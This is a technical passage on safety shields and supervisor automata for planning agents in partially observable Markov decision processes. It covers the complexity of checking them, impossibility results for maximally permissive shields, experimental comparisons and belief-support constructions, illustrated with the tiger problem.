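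For a permissive supervisor, the designer has to find the most dangerous planner, which means solving a POMDP in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for failing. Zhang and colleagues state that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for a finite horizon. However, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, originally proved that finding the best policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE is probably a smaller class than EXPTIME. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, also give PSPACE for finite horizons.

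PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The histories form a tree that branches with every action and observation. If the number of steps is not enormous, polynomial memory is enough to search this tree, because the computer can explore one branch at a time, storing only the current history and a few running totals. At each choice it keeps the highest failure probability, and at each observation it adds the probabilities up. It may still have to visit exponentially many branches. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

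The designer can often merge branches. If two histories of the same length lead to the same belief and the same automaton state, the most dangerous continuation is the same for both. In the tiger problem the belief depends only on the lead, so checking a permissive supervisor over 20 or 1,000 actions is easy. Other problems may have nearly as many beliefs as histories, in which case merging saves little work.

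Zhang and colleagues avoid the full search by sampling. They adapt POMCP, a planning algorithm that simulates many runs and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far, which here means the most dangerous. They note that a good estimate may need a million simulations, which take roughly 10 to 100 seconds. The estimate converges to the true maximum, but after any finite number of runs the search may have missed the worst planner. The estimate is then too low, and a supervisor could appear to meet a safety limit that it violates. The MDP check never underestimates the maximum, so it is a better basis for a guarantee whenever the supervisor can pass it.

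### Why no algorithm can check every permissive supervisor without a time limit

If the limit applies to failing at any time, checking a single-action supervisor still requires only solving a system of linear equations, but no general method can exist for checking permissive supervisors. The smallest supervisor has one accepting state, which allows every action. Checking it means deciding whether any policy causes the bad event with probability above p. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can decide this for every POMDP.

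The difficulty arises even when the agent observes nothing useful, so that a policy is just a list of actions. The POMDP then behaves like a probabilistic finite automaton, which reads a string of letters, moves at random after each one, and accepts the string with some probability. Whether it accepts any string with probability above a given threshold is undecidable. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, showed that the problem remains undecidable for a fixed seven-state automaton where only the starting distribution varies.

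Rote's proof starts from the Post Correspondence Problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Given a list of word pairs, the task is to find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, whose first words join to spell the same text as their second words. For example, taking (a, ab) and then (bc, c) gives abc both times. Other lists have no solution, and the search for one may never end.

Each letter that the automaton reads stands for one of the word pairs. Rote writes the joined texts v and w as strings of digits and treats them as decimal fractions, 0.v and 0.w. By multiplying matrices, one for each letter, he obtains the quantity

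10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²

where |v| is the number of digits in v. If the texts are equal, the squared difference is zero and the quantity is positive. If they differ at all, the squared difference is larger than the tiny first term and the quantity is negative. Further steps turn the matrices into transition probabilities, so that the automaton accepts a string with probability above 1/7 exactly when the string solves the puzzle.

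This becomes a supervision problem if the planner chooses the letters as its actions and also has an action "stop". Stopping in the accepting state triggers the bad event, and stopping in any other state ends the run safely. The supervisor that allows every action keeps the probability of the bad event at or below 1/7 exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could check every permissive supervisor could therefore solve every such puzzle.

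Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that no algorithm can reliably tell POMDPs in which the highest probability of reaching the target exceeds 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. They add that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of states forever in any POMDP, but not the highest probability of reaching it. A designer can therefore estimate the safest planner's probability of avoiding unsafe states, but in general not the most dangerous planner's probability of reaching them, which is the figure needed for a permissive supervisor.

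The designer can still detect every supervisor that breaks its limit. If some planner's probability of ever failing is above p, its probability of failing within some finite number of steps is also above p. Checking horizons of 10, 20, 40 steps and so on will therefore eventually reveal the violation, as it would with the clipped counter. But if the supervisor respects the limit, these checks may go on forever without confirming that it does.

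Some classes of POMDP are easier to check. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state of such a POMDP, it never loses track of it. For this class, they give an algorithm that approximates the highest probability of reaching the target to any desired precision. The class includes the version of the tiger problem in which opening a door ends the run, provided the tiger's location is part of the initial belief and not drawn on leaving a start state. The observation and the action also determine the automaton's next state, so combining a posterior-deterministic POMDP with a supervisor automaton produces another one. A designer can therefore check any supervisor automaton for this version of the tiger problem with no time limit on the run, unless the worst-case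 probability exactly equals the allowed limit.

For other POMDPs, the MDP check is again the practical option. Even without a time limit, it takes polynomial time, for example by linear programming. It rejects the clipped counter, whose worst case is 1, and accepts the counter that fixes the door, whose worst case is 0.030. It may also reject supervisors that are safe for every planner that has no private knowledge.

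### Comparison with finite-state controllers

Most research on limited-memory policies for POMDPs uses finite-state controllers. Junges and colleagues allow these controllers to randomise. The current node and the latest observation determine a probability distribution over actions, and the node, the observation and the chosen action determine a distribution over next nodes.

A single-action supervisor is a deterministic controller of this kind. The controller's nodes are the supervisor's accepting states. In state q with observation z, the controller takes the only action a for which δ(q, ⟨z, a⟩) is an accepting state, and that state is the next node.

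A randomised controller, like a permissive supervisor, allows several actions, but it also fixes their probabilities, so its guarantee is still exact. Suppose that after two agreeing reports a controller opens the indicated door with probability x and otherwise listens until the end of the run. It succeeds with probability 0.7225x and fails with probability 0.0225x. Under the permissive two-report supervisor, the planner chooses x.

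Junges and colleagues leave such probabilities open as parameters. The product is then a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas in these parameters, and it represents every controller with a given number of nodes. A designer can then look for the parameter values that meet a requirement. For the agent in the example to succeed with probability at least 0.5, x must be at least 0.692. The planner can choose any x in that range and still meet the requirement.

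A supervisor automaton cannot enforce a rule like this, because in any one run it observes the planner's action but not the probability with which the planner chose it. The supervisor would need to randomise itself. If, with probability 0.692, it forces the agent to open the door and otherwise leaves the choice to the planner, every planner succeeds with probability at least 0.5, and the limit of 0.0225 on failure still holds.

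Finding a good controller is harder than checking one. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) compares how hard the search is for several kinds of controller. Deciding whether some deterministic controller of limited size meets a given performance target is NP-hard, even if the agent sees the full state. This problem is in NP, because a computer can check a guessed controller by solving linear equations. For randomised controllers, the paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, in PSPACE, and at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, which is not known to be in NP. The designer of a single-action supervisor faces the same kind of search, although the result can be checked quickly.

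An exact guarantee also applies only to the controller that the designer checked. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent neural network as the planner, which can handle POMDPs too large for existing solvers. The network's memory is a vector of real numbers, so its product with the POMDP is not a finite Markov chain, and in general its performance can only be estimated by simulation. The paper therefore extracts a finite-state controller that imitates the network on sampled runs, and calculates the controller's exact value. That value does not apply to the network, which may act differently after histories that the samples missed. A permissive supervisor with a checked limit on failure could let the network itself choose the actions, and the limit would hold as long as the network's only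 information about the hidden state is the history.

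## Why a probability limit has no single most permissive supervisor

The two-report supervisor is stricter than it needs to be, since its worst-case risk is 0.0225 and the limit is 0.1. A designer could therefore add permissions. But in general, no supervisor can allow every policy that respects the limit without also allowing some that exceed it, because each permission can use up part of the limit and leave less for the others.

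### Two permissions that exclude each other

The supervisor could also let the agent open the right-hand door after a single hear-left. The only change to its table is that, in q₁, the letter ⟨hear-left, open-right⟩ leads to qD instead of ×. The first report is hear-left with probability 0.5 and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so if the planner uses the new permission, runs that begin with hear-left add 0.075 to the probability of meeting the tiger. Runs that begin with hear-right still follow the old rules and add at most 0.01125. The total is at most 0.08625, which is within the limit.

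By symmetry, the designer could instead let the agent open the left-hand door after a single hear-right, with the same worst-case risk of 0.08625. But a supervisor that grants both permissions lets the agent open a door after its first report, whatever it hears, which raises the risk to 0.15.

The supervisor with the hear-left permission can be slightly more permissive and also let the agent open either door after hear-left followed by hear-right. The tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one adds 0.1275 × 0.5 = 0.06375 to the risk. Together with the 0.01125 from two hear-lefts, this makes 0.075, the same as the risk of opening the right-hand door after the first report. The planner either opens that door at once or listens again, so the worst case stays at 0.08625. This holds only for planners that know only the history; one that could see the tiger would reach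 0.15. Any further permission within the three actions would exceed the limit.

With a horizon of three actions, the tiger problem has 123 deterministic policies, of which 24 respect the probability limit. This count treats policies that differ only at histories they never reach as the same policy.

| Supervisor | Policies allowed | Of these, over the limit | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-report | 4 | 0 | 0.0225 |
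| hear-left permission, enlarged | 14 | 0 | 0.08625 |
| hear-right permission, enlarged | 14 | 0 | 0.08625 |
| both combined | 49 | 25 | 0.15 |

The two enlarged supervisors both allow the four policies that the two-report supervisor allows, and between them they allow all 24 policies that satisfy the limit. A supervisor that allows all 24 also allows 25 policies that violate it.

### History mixing

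The supervisor allows these 25 policies because it observes only one run at a time. When a run begins with hear-left, the supervisor cannot check what the planner would have done after hear-right.

One policy opens the right-hand door if the first observation is hear-left, and otherwise only listens. Its mirror image opens the left-hand door if the first observation is hear-right. Each policy has a risk of 0.075. An automaton that allows both must accept ⟨start, listen⟩⟨hear-left, open-right⟩ and ⟨start, listen⟩⟨hear-right, open-left⟩. It therefore also allows a planner that opens a door in either case, which has a risk of 0.15, and a planner that never opens a door.

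Heck and colleagues call this history mixing. A policy belongs to the mixture of a set of policies if every history it can produce, including the choices made along the way, is one that some policy in the set can produce. They prove that a shield allowing every policy in a set also allows every policy in its mixture.

The automaton that Zhang and colleagues construct from a set of policies therefore allows every policy formed by mixing them, so it represents the set exactly only if mixing produces no new policies. Mixing the 24 policies that respect the tiger limit does produce new ones, so no automaton allows exactly those 24.

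Mixing is a problem only when chance affects what the agent observes. If the agent's actions determined its observations, a deterministic policy could produce only one string of full length. The designer could then judge each string separately and allow all those within the limit, which would give the largest supervisor. A limit of zero also has a largest supervisor, because the designer must forbid any string that carries risk, whatever else the supervisor allows.

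With a positive limit, the risks of different strings add up. Zhang and colleagues note that a string may have to be removed even if it respects the limit by itself, so their learning procedure has to choose which strings to remove.

### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues prove that this result extends beyond the tiger problem. They call a shield safe if it keeps every planner within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with a planner that would stay within the limit without it. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP for which no shield is both.

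The proof uses a limit of 0.5. The agent first moves to state s₁ or state s₂ with probability 1/2 each. In both states it can take a safe action, which ends the run harmlessly, or a risky one, which always leads to the bad state. A planner that takes the risky action in only one of the two states fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, but a planner that takes it in both always fails.

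Suppose the reckless planner is in s₁ and proposes the risky action. Up to this point it has behaved exactly like a planner that takes the risky action only in s₁. A maximally permissive shield must not interfere with that planner, so it has to allow the reckless planner's action too. The same argument applies in s₂. The shield therefore never blocks the reckless planner, and so is not safe.

For other limits, only the probabilities at the start need to change. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the start could lead to s₁, s₂ and the bad state with probability 0.05 each, and to the harmless end with probability 0.85. The total probability of reaching the bad state is then 0.1 if the risk is taken in one of s₁ and s₂, and 0.15 if it is taken in both.

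A larger automaton would not help, because the theorem covers shields with unlimited memory, including those with access to the probabilities a planner uses to randomise.

The theorem also applies to POMDPs, because every MDP is a POMDP. So there is in general no largest supervisor. For each policy within the limit, there is a single-action supervisor that allows it. A largest supervisor would have to include all of these supervisors, which would make it both safe and maximally permissive.

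### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield observes only the current run, so its rule must depend on an assumption about what the planner would do in other runs. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, based on the assumption that the planner would act as safely as possible in all other runs, and a pessimistic shield, based on the opposite assumption.

Both use four quantities. V_min(s) and V_max(s) are the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the bad state from state s. Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) are the same probabilities if the planner first makes the choice d, which may be an action or a distribution over actions. Let s₀, …, sₜ be the states of a history, dₖ₊₁ the choice made in sₖ, and Prₖ the probability of the history's first k steps. Then

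incurred risk = Σₖ Prₖ · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ))

incurred safety = Σₖ Prₖ · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ₊₁))

where k runs from 0 to t, so the sums include the choice the planner is now proposing. Incurred risk measures how much the choices along this run have raised the probability of failure above its minimum. Incurred safety measures how far they have lowered it below its maximum.

With a limit p, the optimistic shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most p − V_min(s₀). The pessimistic shield allows it if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − p. If its condition fails, each shield restricts the planner to the safest actions, those that leave V_min unchanged.

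In the paper's example, an agent must complete three steps. In each of the first two, it can take a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, or a safe one. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The total probability of failure is 0.1 if the agent takes no risky actions, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes two. The limit is 0.2, so the agent can take one risky action but not two.

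Suppose the planner proposes to toss a fair coin between the two actions in the first step. The incurred risk is

0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045

The optimistic shield has a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it allows the coin toss. The incurred safety is

0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405

The pessimistic shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the coin toss and makes the agent take the safe action. That brings the incurred safety to 0.081, and the shield then allows the risky action in the second step.

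The optimistic shield is too permissive here. If the planner always takes the risk in the second step, the incurred risk rises to 0.0855 in runs where the coin flip selected the risky action and to 0.09 in the others. Both are within the budget, so the shield never intervenes, but the agent's total risk is 0.2305.

This matches what Heck and colleagues prove in general. The optimistic shield is maximally permissive but not safe, because it guarantees only that the choices in any one run are consistent with some planner that respects the limit. The pessimistic shield is safe, and it blocks a choice only if the choices so far are consistent with some planner that breaks the limit.

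The same definitions apply to the tiger problem if beliefs replace states. Listening forever has no risk, so the optimistic shield has a budget of 0.1. Opening the right-hand door after a first hear-left uses 0.075 of it, and so does opening the left-hand door after a first hear-right. The shield therefore allows both, along with the rest of the 49 policies in the table.

The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. A run that begins with hear-left or hear-right can accumulate at most 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, so the agent can only listen. This shield is therefore stricter than the two-report supervisor.

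### Saturated shields

Some shields between these extremes are safe but cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call these shields saturated and prove that every MDP has at least one, although the proof gives no general method for finding one.

A probability limit usually allows many supervisors that cannot be made more permissive without exceeding it. In the five-state example, a shield can let the planner take the risk with probability at most x in s₁ and at most 1 − x in s₂. Each x between 0 and 1 gives a different saturated shield with a worst-case risk of exactly 0.5. A supervisor automaton reads actions, not probabilities, so it can only implement the two extremes, x = 0 and x = 1. Similarly, in the tiger problem with a limit of 0.1, the two enlarged supervisors are the only automata that cannot be made more permissive, apart from differences that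 don't affect the first three actions.

A designer can build a safe shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions and working through a list of histories and proposed choices, such as a log of the agent's past behaviour. The designer adds each choice that keeps the worst case within the limit and skips the rest. The shield is safe at every stage and gradually approaches a saturated one.

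The result depends on the order of the list. If the tiger agent's log begins with a run in which it opened the right-hand door after one hear-left, the shield will permit that action and can never also permit opening the left-hand door after one hear-right. An early entry that the planner rarely uses can therefore block a more useful one later.

The designer can also extend the shield while the agent is working, but only between runs. If the supervisor could add permissions during a run, it would permit opening the right-hand door in a run that began with hear-left, and the left-hand door in a run that began with hear-right. Each addition looks safe within its own run, but together they would let the planner open a door after either report, with a risk of 0.15. Heck and colleagues use the same argument to prove that updating a shield at every step can allow unsafe policies.

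Alternatively, the planner could commit in advance to dividing the limit between different kinds of run. For instance, it could allot 0.08 of the 0.1 to runs that begin with hear-left and 0.02 to those that begin with hear-right. The supervisor could then check each kind of run against its own share. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, adding information to the states of the MDP so that a policy can track its own safety budget, and restricting the agent's actions accordingly. If the model of the risks is correct, the guarantee holds both during and after training. However, the planner has to be designed to work with a budget, whereas an ordinary shield works with any planner.

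### How the shields performed

Before these constructions, engineers mostly used δ-shields, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). A δ-shield blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available in the current state. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) with a factor of 1/2, if the safest policy fails with probability 10 per cent, the shield allows any action after which the agent can still keep the risk to at most 20 per cent.

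The method is simple, and in tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, Jansen and colleagues found that shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn. But a δ-shield evaluates each action separately, without tracking the risks already taken, so a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable total risk. It also compares risks by their ratio, so if the safest policy has no risk, it blocks any action with a positive risk. In the tiger problem, it would never let the agent open a door. An additive variant avoids this by using the difference between the risks instead.

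Heck and colleagues compared the old and new shields on four models:

- a corridor with slippery cells and a pit (15 states);
- a device that has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out (797 states);
- a small drone-delivery task (1,859 states);
- a larger drone-delivery task (about 87,000 states).

The experiments used three agents for each model, a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. With three limits for each, this made 36 combinations, and in all of them some policy could avoid failure entirely.

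The additive δ-shield broke the limit in 12 of the 36 cases. In many of the others, it blocked as much as a classical shield, which allows only the safest actions. The designer has to tune δ by hand, and the results often jumped between these extremes.

The table shows the share of the greedy agent's actions that each shield allowed under a limit of 0.2, with the resulting risk in brackets. The "built from a log" shields add choices one at a time, here from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. The memoryless version does the same but bases its decisions only on the current state.

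| Model | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log | Built from a log, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100% (0.125) | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) | 74% (0.125) |
| battery | 100% (0.479) | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 91% (0.097) | 92% (0.155) |
| small drone task | 100% (0.240) | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 66% (0.200) | 24% (0.054) |
| large drone task | 100% (0.912) | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 74% (0.200) | 16% (0) |

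The log-based shield stayed within the limit every time, as the theory guarantees, and was usually far more permissive than the classical one. In the large drone task, however, the δ-shield happened to be both safe and more permissive than the log-based shield. A version that started without a log and learned during operation did nearly as well as the log-based shield.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. The pessimistic shield allowed about the same actions as the classical one. The optimistic shield never blocked the random agent in the corridor, and the agent failed in about 73 per cent of runs even when the limit was 0.05. A random agent can produce many different histories, so each has a tiny probability and the risk incurred along each one stays small.

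The effect of removing the shield's memory varied by model. Without memory, the shield allowed a smaller share of actions in 23 of the 36 combinations, a larger share in eight and the same share in five. It allowed fewer in some combinations because, as in the three-step example, whether the second risk is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already taken the first. It allowed more in others because one logged choice determines what it allows after every history that ends in the same state, whereas a shield with memory has to encounter each history separately.

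The shields needed modest computing resources. Every shield handled at least 700 decisions per second and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases the log-based shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

### Scoring permissiveness with penalties

When several supervisors are maximal, the designer needs a way to choose among them. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* proposed one in 2015. The designer assigns a penalty for forbidding each action in each state, then looks for the controller with the lowest total penalty among those that guarantee the requirement. The paper covers MDPs and games in which an opponent controls part of the environment.

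In the tiger problem, the designer could set a penalty of 1 for forbidding open-right after a first hear-left, 1 for forbidding open-left after a first hear-right, and 0 for everything else. The two-report supervisor then has a penalty of 2, and each of the two enlarged supervisors has a penalty of 1. If the right-hand door matters more, the designer can raise the penalty for forbidding open-right to 2. The enlarged supervisor that permits open-right after a first hear-left then has a penalty of 1, while the other has a penalty of 2.

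A total penalty can be static, a plain sum over all states, or dynamic, a sum that weights each state's penalty by how likely the agent is to reach that state. A dynamic total suits a designer who doesn't mind strict rules in situations that rarely occur.

Randomising the permissions can lower the penalty further. Suppose the supervisor always grants the hear-left permission, and after a first hear-right it lets the agent open the left-hand door with probability 0.215. The worst-case risk is

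0.785 × 0.08625 + 0.215 × 0.15 ≈ 0.09996

which is just within the limit. With both penalties at 1, the expected penalty is 0.785, lower than any deterministic supervisor can achieve.

With randomisation, however, there may be no best controller. Suppose an agent can wait or leave, and the requirement is that it eventually leaves. A controller that forbids waiting with some small probability ε at each step meets this requirement, because sooner or later the agent has to leave. The static penalty is proportional to ε, so a smaller ε is always better, but at ε = 0 the agent may wait forever. Deterministic controllers without memory don't have this problem, since there are only finitely many of them.

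Finding the best controller is NP-hard in all these variants. The proof encodes the knapsack problem of choosing items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. The penalties correspond to the weights, and each item's value is its contribution to meeting the requirement. As with finite-state controllers, the problem is in NP if the controller is deterministic, and in PSPACE and at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots if it is randomised. Building a shield from a log avoids this search because it only looks for additions that stay within the limit, not for the best combination.

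The paper solves the problem with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, a variable y is 1 if the controller allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Another variable, x, represents the worst-case risk from s. For each allowed action, x must be at least the average risk of the states that can follow. Subtracting 1 − y from that average removes the constraint for forbidden actions, because no risk exceeds 1. The solver minimises the total penalty for forbidden actions. Its solutions improve as it runs, and each one guarantees the requirement, so the designer can stop it early.

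The method worked on models with up to about 97,000 states. The faster of two commercial solvers took between half a second and three and a half minutes to find the best deterministic controller, whereas finding a single policy that met the requirement took less than six seconds. In one case, households in a local electricity scheme could gain by ignoring a rule that made them delay their consumption at random. Limiting the probability of such behaviour to 0.1 incurred a penalty of 52, which rose to 186 when the limit was 0.01.

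These controllers have no memory, so as they stand they are unsuitable for most POMDPs. For a fixed number of steps, the designer can solve this by treating every history as a separate state, as Heck and colleagues suggest for MDPs without cycles. The resulting program is tiny for the tiger problem's seven decision points, but a run of 20 actions would have more than a million decision points.

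## Forbidding failure outright by tracking the possible states

If the limit is zero, allowing one safe action never requires forbidding another, and a greatest supervisor exists. Heck and colleagues confirm that classical shields, which enforce a limit of zero, are safe and maximally permissive.

To rule out failure, this supervisor only has to track which hidden states are possible, however unlikely, so it needs no probabilities.

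### Building the supervisor

The belief support B is the set of hidden states that are still possible, given the history. If the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

Update(B, a, z) = { s′ : O(s′, z) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B }

The updated set of possible states contains every state the world could have moved to that could also have produced z. This is the same update as Bayes' rule, except that it tracks only which states are possible and not their probabilities.

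The designer next finds the supports from which the agent can avoid the bad states forever:

1. List all supports that contain no bad state.
2. Cross off every support from which the agent cannot be sure of staying on the list. These are the supports where each action could be followed by an observation that leads to a support not on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The supports left on the list form the winning region, W. In each of them, the supervisor allows exactly the actions that keep the support in W, whatever the agent observes. At least one such action exists, because step 2 crossed off any support without one, so the supervisor is non-blocking.

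The designer can turn this into a supervisor automaton. Each letter ⟨z, a⟩ pairs an observation with the action that follows it, so the automaton's state is the set of hidden states that are possible just before the next observation. When it reads ⟨z, a⟩, it drops the hidden states that cannot produce z and replaces the rest with all their possible successors under a. The new set is an accepting state if every observation that can follow leaves a support in W. All other sets merge into the sink, ×. There are 2^|S| − 1 non-empty sets of hidden states, so the automaton has at most 2^|S| states, including the sink.

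The procedure needs no time limit, although without one, no algorithm can check every permissive supervisor against a positive limit on the probability of failure. A policy has probability zero of ever failing exactly when none of its possible finite histories can end in a bad state. Checking this requires only the supports, and there are finitely many of them.

### Why it allows every safe policy

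A planner that takes only allowed actions never fails, because its support stays in W and no support in W contains a bad state.

Conversely, take any policy that never fails, and let V be the set of all supports that can arise under it. Since every state in a support has positive probability and the policy never fails, no support in V contains a bad state, so step 1 lists all of V. At each support in V, the policy's action keeps the next support in V whatever the agent observes. Step 2 therefore cannot cross off any support in V while all of V is on the list. So V is part of W, and the supervisor allows every action the policy takes.

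So the supervisor allows all policies that never fail, and no others.

If the procedure crosses off the support that contains only the initial state, every policy has some risk, and that risk cannot be arbitrarily small. Under any deterministic policy, some run of at most 2^|S| steps ends in a bad state with probability at least m^(2^|S|), where m is the smallest positive probability of a transition together with its observation. This bound is usually tiny, but it is the same for every policy.

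### The tiger with noisy and perfect reports

In the running example, the first listen leads to the support {tiger-left, tiger-right}. Either report is possible in both states, so no number of reports removes either state from the support. After 100 hear-lefts in a row, the probability that the tiger is on the right is below 10⁻⁷⁵, but it is not zero. Opening either door could still lead to "met", so the supervisor allows only listening, forever, and would do so even if the reports were right 99.9999 per cent of the time.

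If the reports are always right, a single one settles the matter:

| Possible states before the observation | Latest observation | listen | open-left | open-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {start} | start | {tiger-left, tiger-right} | × | × |
| {tiger-left, tiger-right} | hear-left | {tiger-left} | × | {safe} |
| {tiger-left, tiger-right} | hear-right | {tiger-right} | {safe} | × |
| {tiger-left} | hear-left | {tiger-left} | × | {safe} |
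| {tiger-right} | hear-right | {tiger-right} | {safe} | × |
| {safe} | ended | {safe} | {safe} | {safe} |

Including the sink, the automaton uses six of its 32 possible states. The agent has to listen once and may then open the door opposite the one reported.

Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, describe a tiger problem that lies between these two. Most reports are noisy, but occasionally the agent gets an unmistakable one, which occurs only if the tiger is on the side it indicates. Suppose this happens on one listen in a hundred. The supervisor then makes the agent listen until the first unmistakable report, which takes 100 listens on average, and from then on allows it to open the safe door. The noisy reports don't affect what the supervisor allows.

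### Adding a goal

An agent that listens forever stays safe but never reaches a goal, so a designer may also require it to reach one. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies such requirements, called reach-avoid specifications, under which the agent must reach a goal state with probability one and have zero probability of reaching a bad state.

To find the winning region for such a requirement, the designer also removes every support from which no sequence of allowed actions and possible observations leads to the goal. This may leave other supports without an allowed action or a route to the goal, so the designer repeats both checks until nothing changes. From each remaining support, the agent has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. If it doesn't reach the goal in that time, it is still in the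 winning region and can try again, so the probability that it has not reached the goal shrinks to zero as the attempts continue.

Suppose the goal in the tiger problem is the state "safe". If all reports are noisy, the agent can't reach that state without risking the wrong door, so the procedure removes every support the agent can reach and no supervisor exists. An agent that waits until it has heard ten more reports for one side than for the other would open the wrong door only about three times in 100 million runs, but the requirement rules out even that risk. If occasional reports are unmistakable, the agent can meet the requirement.

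The resulting supervisor is again the most permissive one, allowing every policy that meets the requirement. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) proves that a policy cannot reach the goal with probability one if it ever has a positive probability of taking an action outside the allowed set.

Checking supports alone works if the agent can tell when it has reached the goal. Suppose a job finishes with probability 1/2 at each step and the agent cannot see whether it has. The job is certain to finish eventually, but "unfinished" never leaves the support, so a search for supports containing only goal states would miss that the goal is reached. The designer then has to track the actual state together with the support. Belly and colleagues show that for requirements about what happens infinitely often, analyzing supports alone can be wrong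 in either direction, but they prove it is correct if every transition has some chance of revealing the new state exactly, as in their tiger problem.

### Making sure that the agent gets there

The supervisor keeps the goal reachable but cannot make the agent go there. In the tiger problem with reports that are always correct, listening is always allowed, so the agent may keep listening even after a report has revealed where the tiger is.

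Further assumptions about the planner close this gap. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, call a policy fair if, in any state that it visits infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often. They state these guarantees:

- If the requirement is only to avoid bad states, every policy that keeps to the allowed actions meets it.
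- If the requirement also includes a goal, every fair policy that keeps to the allowed actions meets it.
- A reach-avoid shield remains valid if the model's transition probabilities are wrong, provided the model has exactly the same possible transitions as the real system.
- A shield that only avoids bad states remains valid even if the model includes transitions that cannot really happen.

The tiger supervisor is therefore the same whether the noisy reports are right 85 or 65 per cent of the time. A designer who doesn't know which transitions are possible has to learn them from data. To do this, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known minimum transition probability.

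Junges and colleagues define fairness in terms of supports, so that a fair policy takes every action infinitely often in each support that keeps recurring. This is too weak for planners that follow a fixed schedule. For example, suppose a gate is open at every second step, but the agent cannot see it and doesn't know whether it opens at even or odd steps. Pushing the gate when it is open works half the time, and a failed push looks the same as pushing a closed gate, so the support always contains both "open now" and "closed now". A planner that pushes at even steps and waits at odd ones takes both actions infinitely often in this support, but it never gets through if the gate opens at odd steps.

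The definition by Carr and colleagues excludes this planner because it never pushes in the state "open now". A designer can enforce the simple condition that every allowed action has at least some fixed probability at each step. Chatterjee and colleagues use such a policy, which chooses uniformly at random among the allowed actions.

Even then, reaching the goal may take an extremely long time. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a problem that places the agent in one of several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. All positions in all loops look the same. The agent can safely try to leave only from the last position of its loop, and at each step it has a 1/2 chance of being sent back to the start, which it can observe.

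With loops of length 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the agent can be sure of being at the last position only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 consecutive observations without a restart. Such a run eventually occurs with probability one, but the expected number of steps exceeds 10⁶⁹⁵. The problem also shows that the exponential size of the automaton is sometimes unavoidable, since the problem has only 31 hidden states but any supervisor that permits the safe attempt has to count to 2,310.

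### Computing winning regions

Deciding whether a support is winning for a reach-avoid requirement is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every POMDP. Junges and colleagues first tried the direct method, which builds the graph of all supports in compressed form and analyses it with a standard model checker. This method solved only 3 of their 12 test problems within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

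Their faster method looks for simple policies using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. (They use an extended type that also handles numbers.) One set of variables records which actions the policy may take after each observation, and another records which hidden states it can reach. Each state also has a rank, which measures progress towards the goal. The conditions are that:

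- the policy has at least one action for each observation;
- it reaches no bad state;
- if it reaches a state, it also reaches everything that can follow under its actions;
- every state it reaches, other than a goal state, has a possible successor of lower rank.

A solution gives a memoryless policy and a set of supports from which it wins. The method then adds these supports to the goals and searches again, so a later policy can lead into an earlier one.

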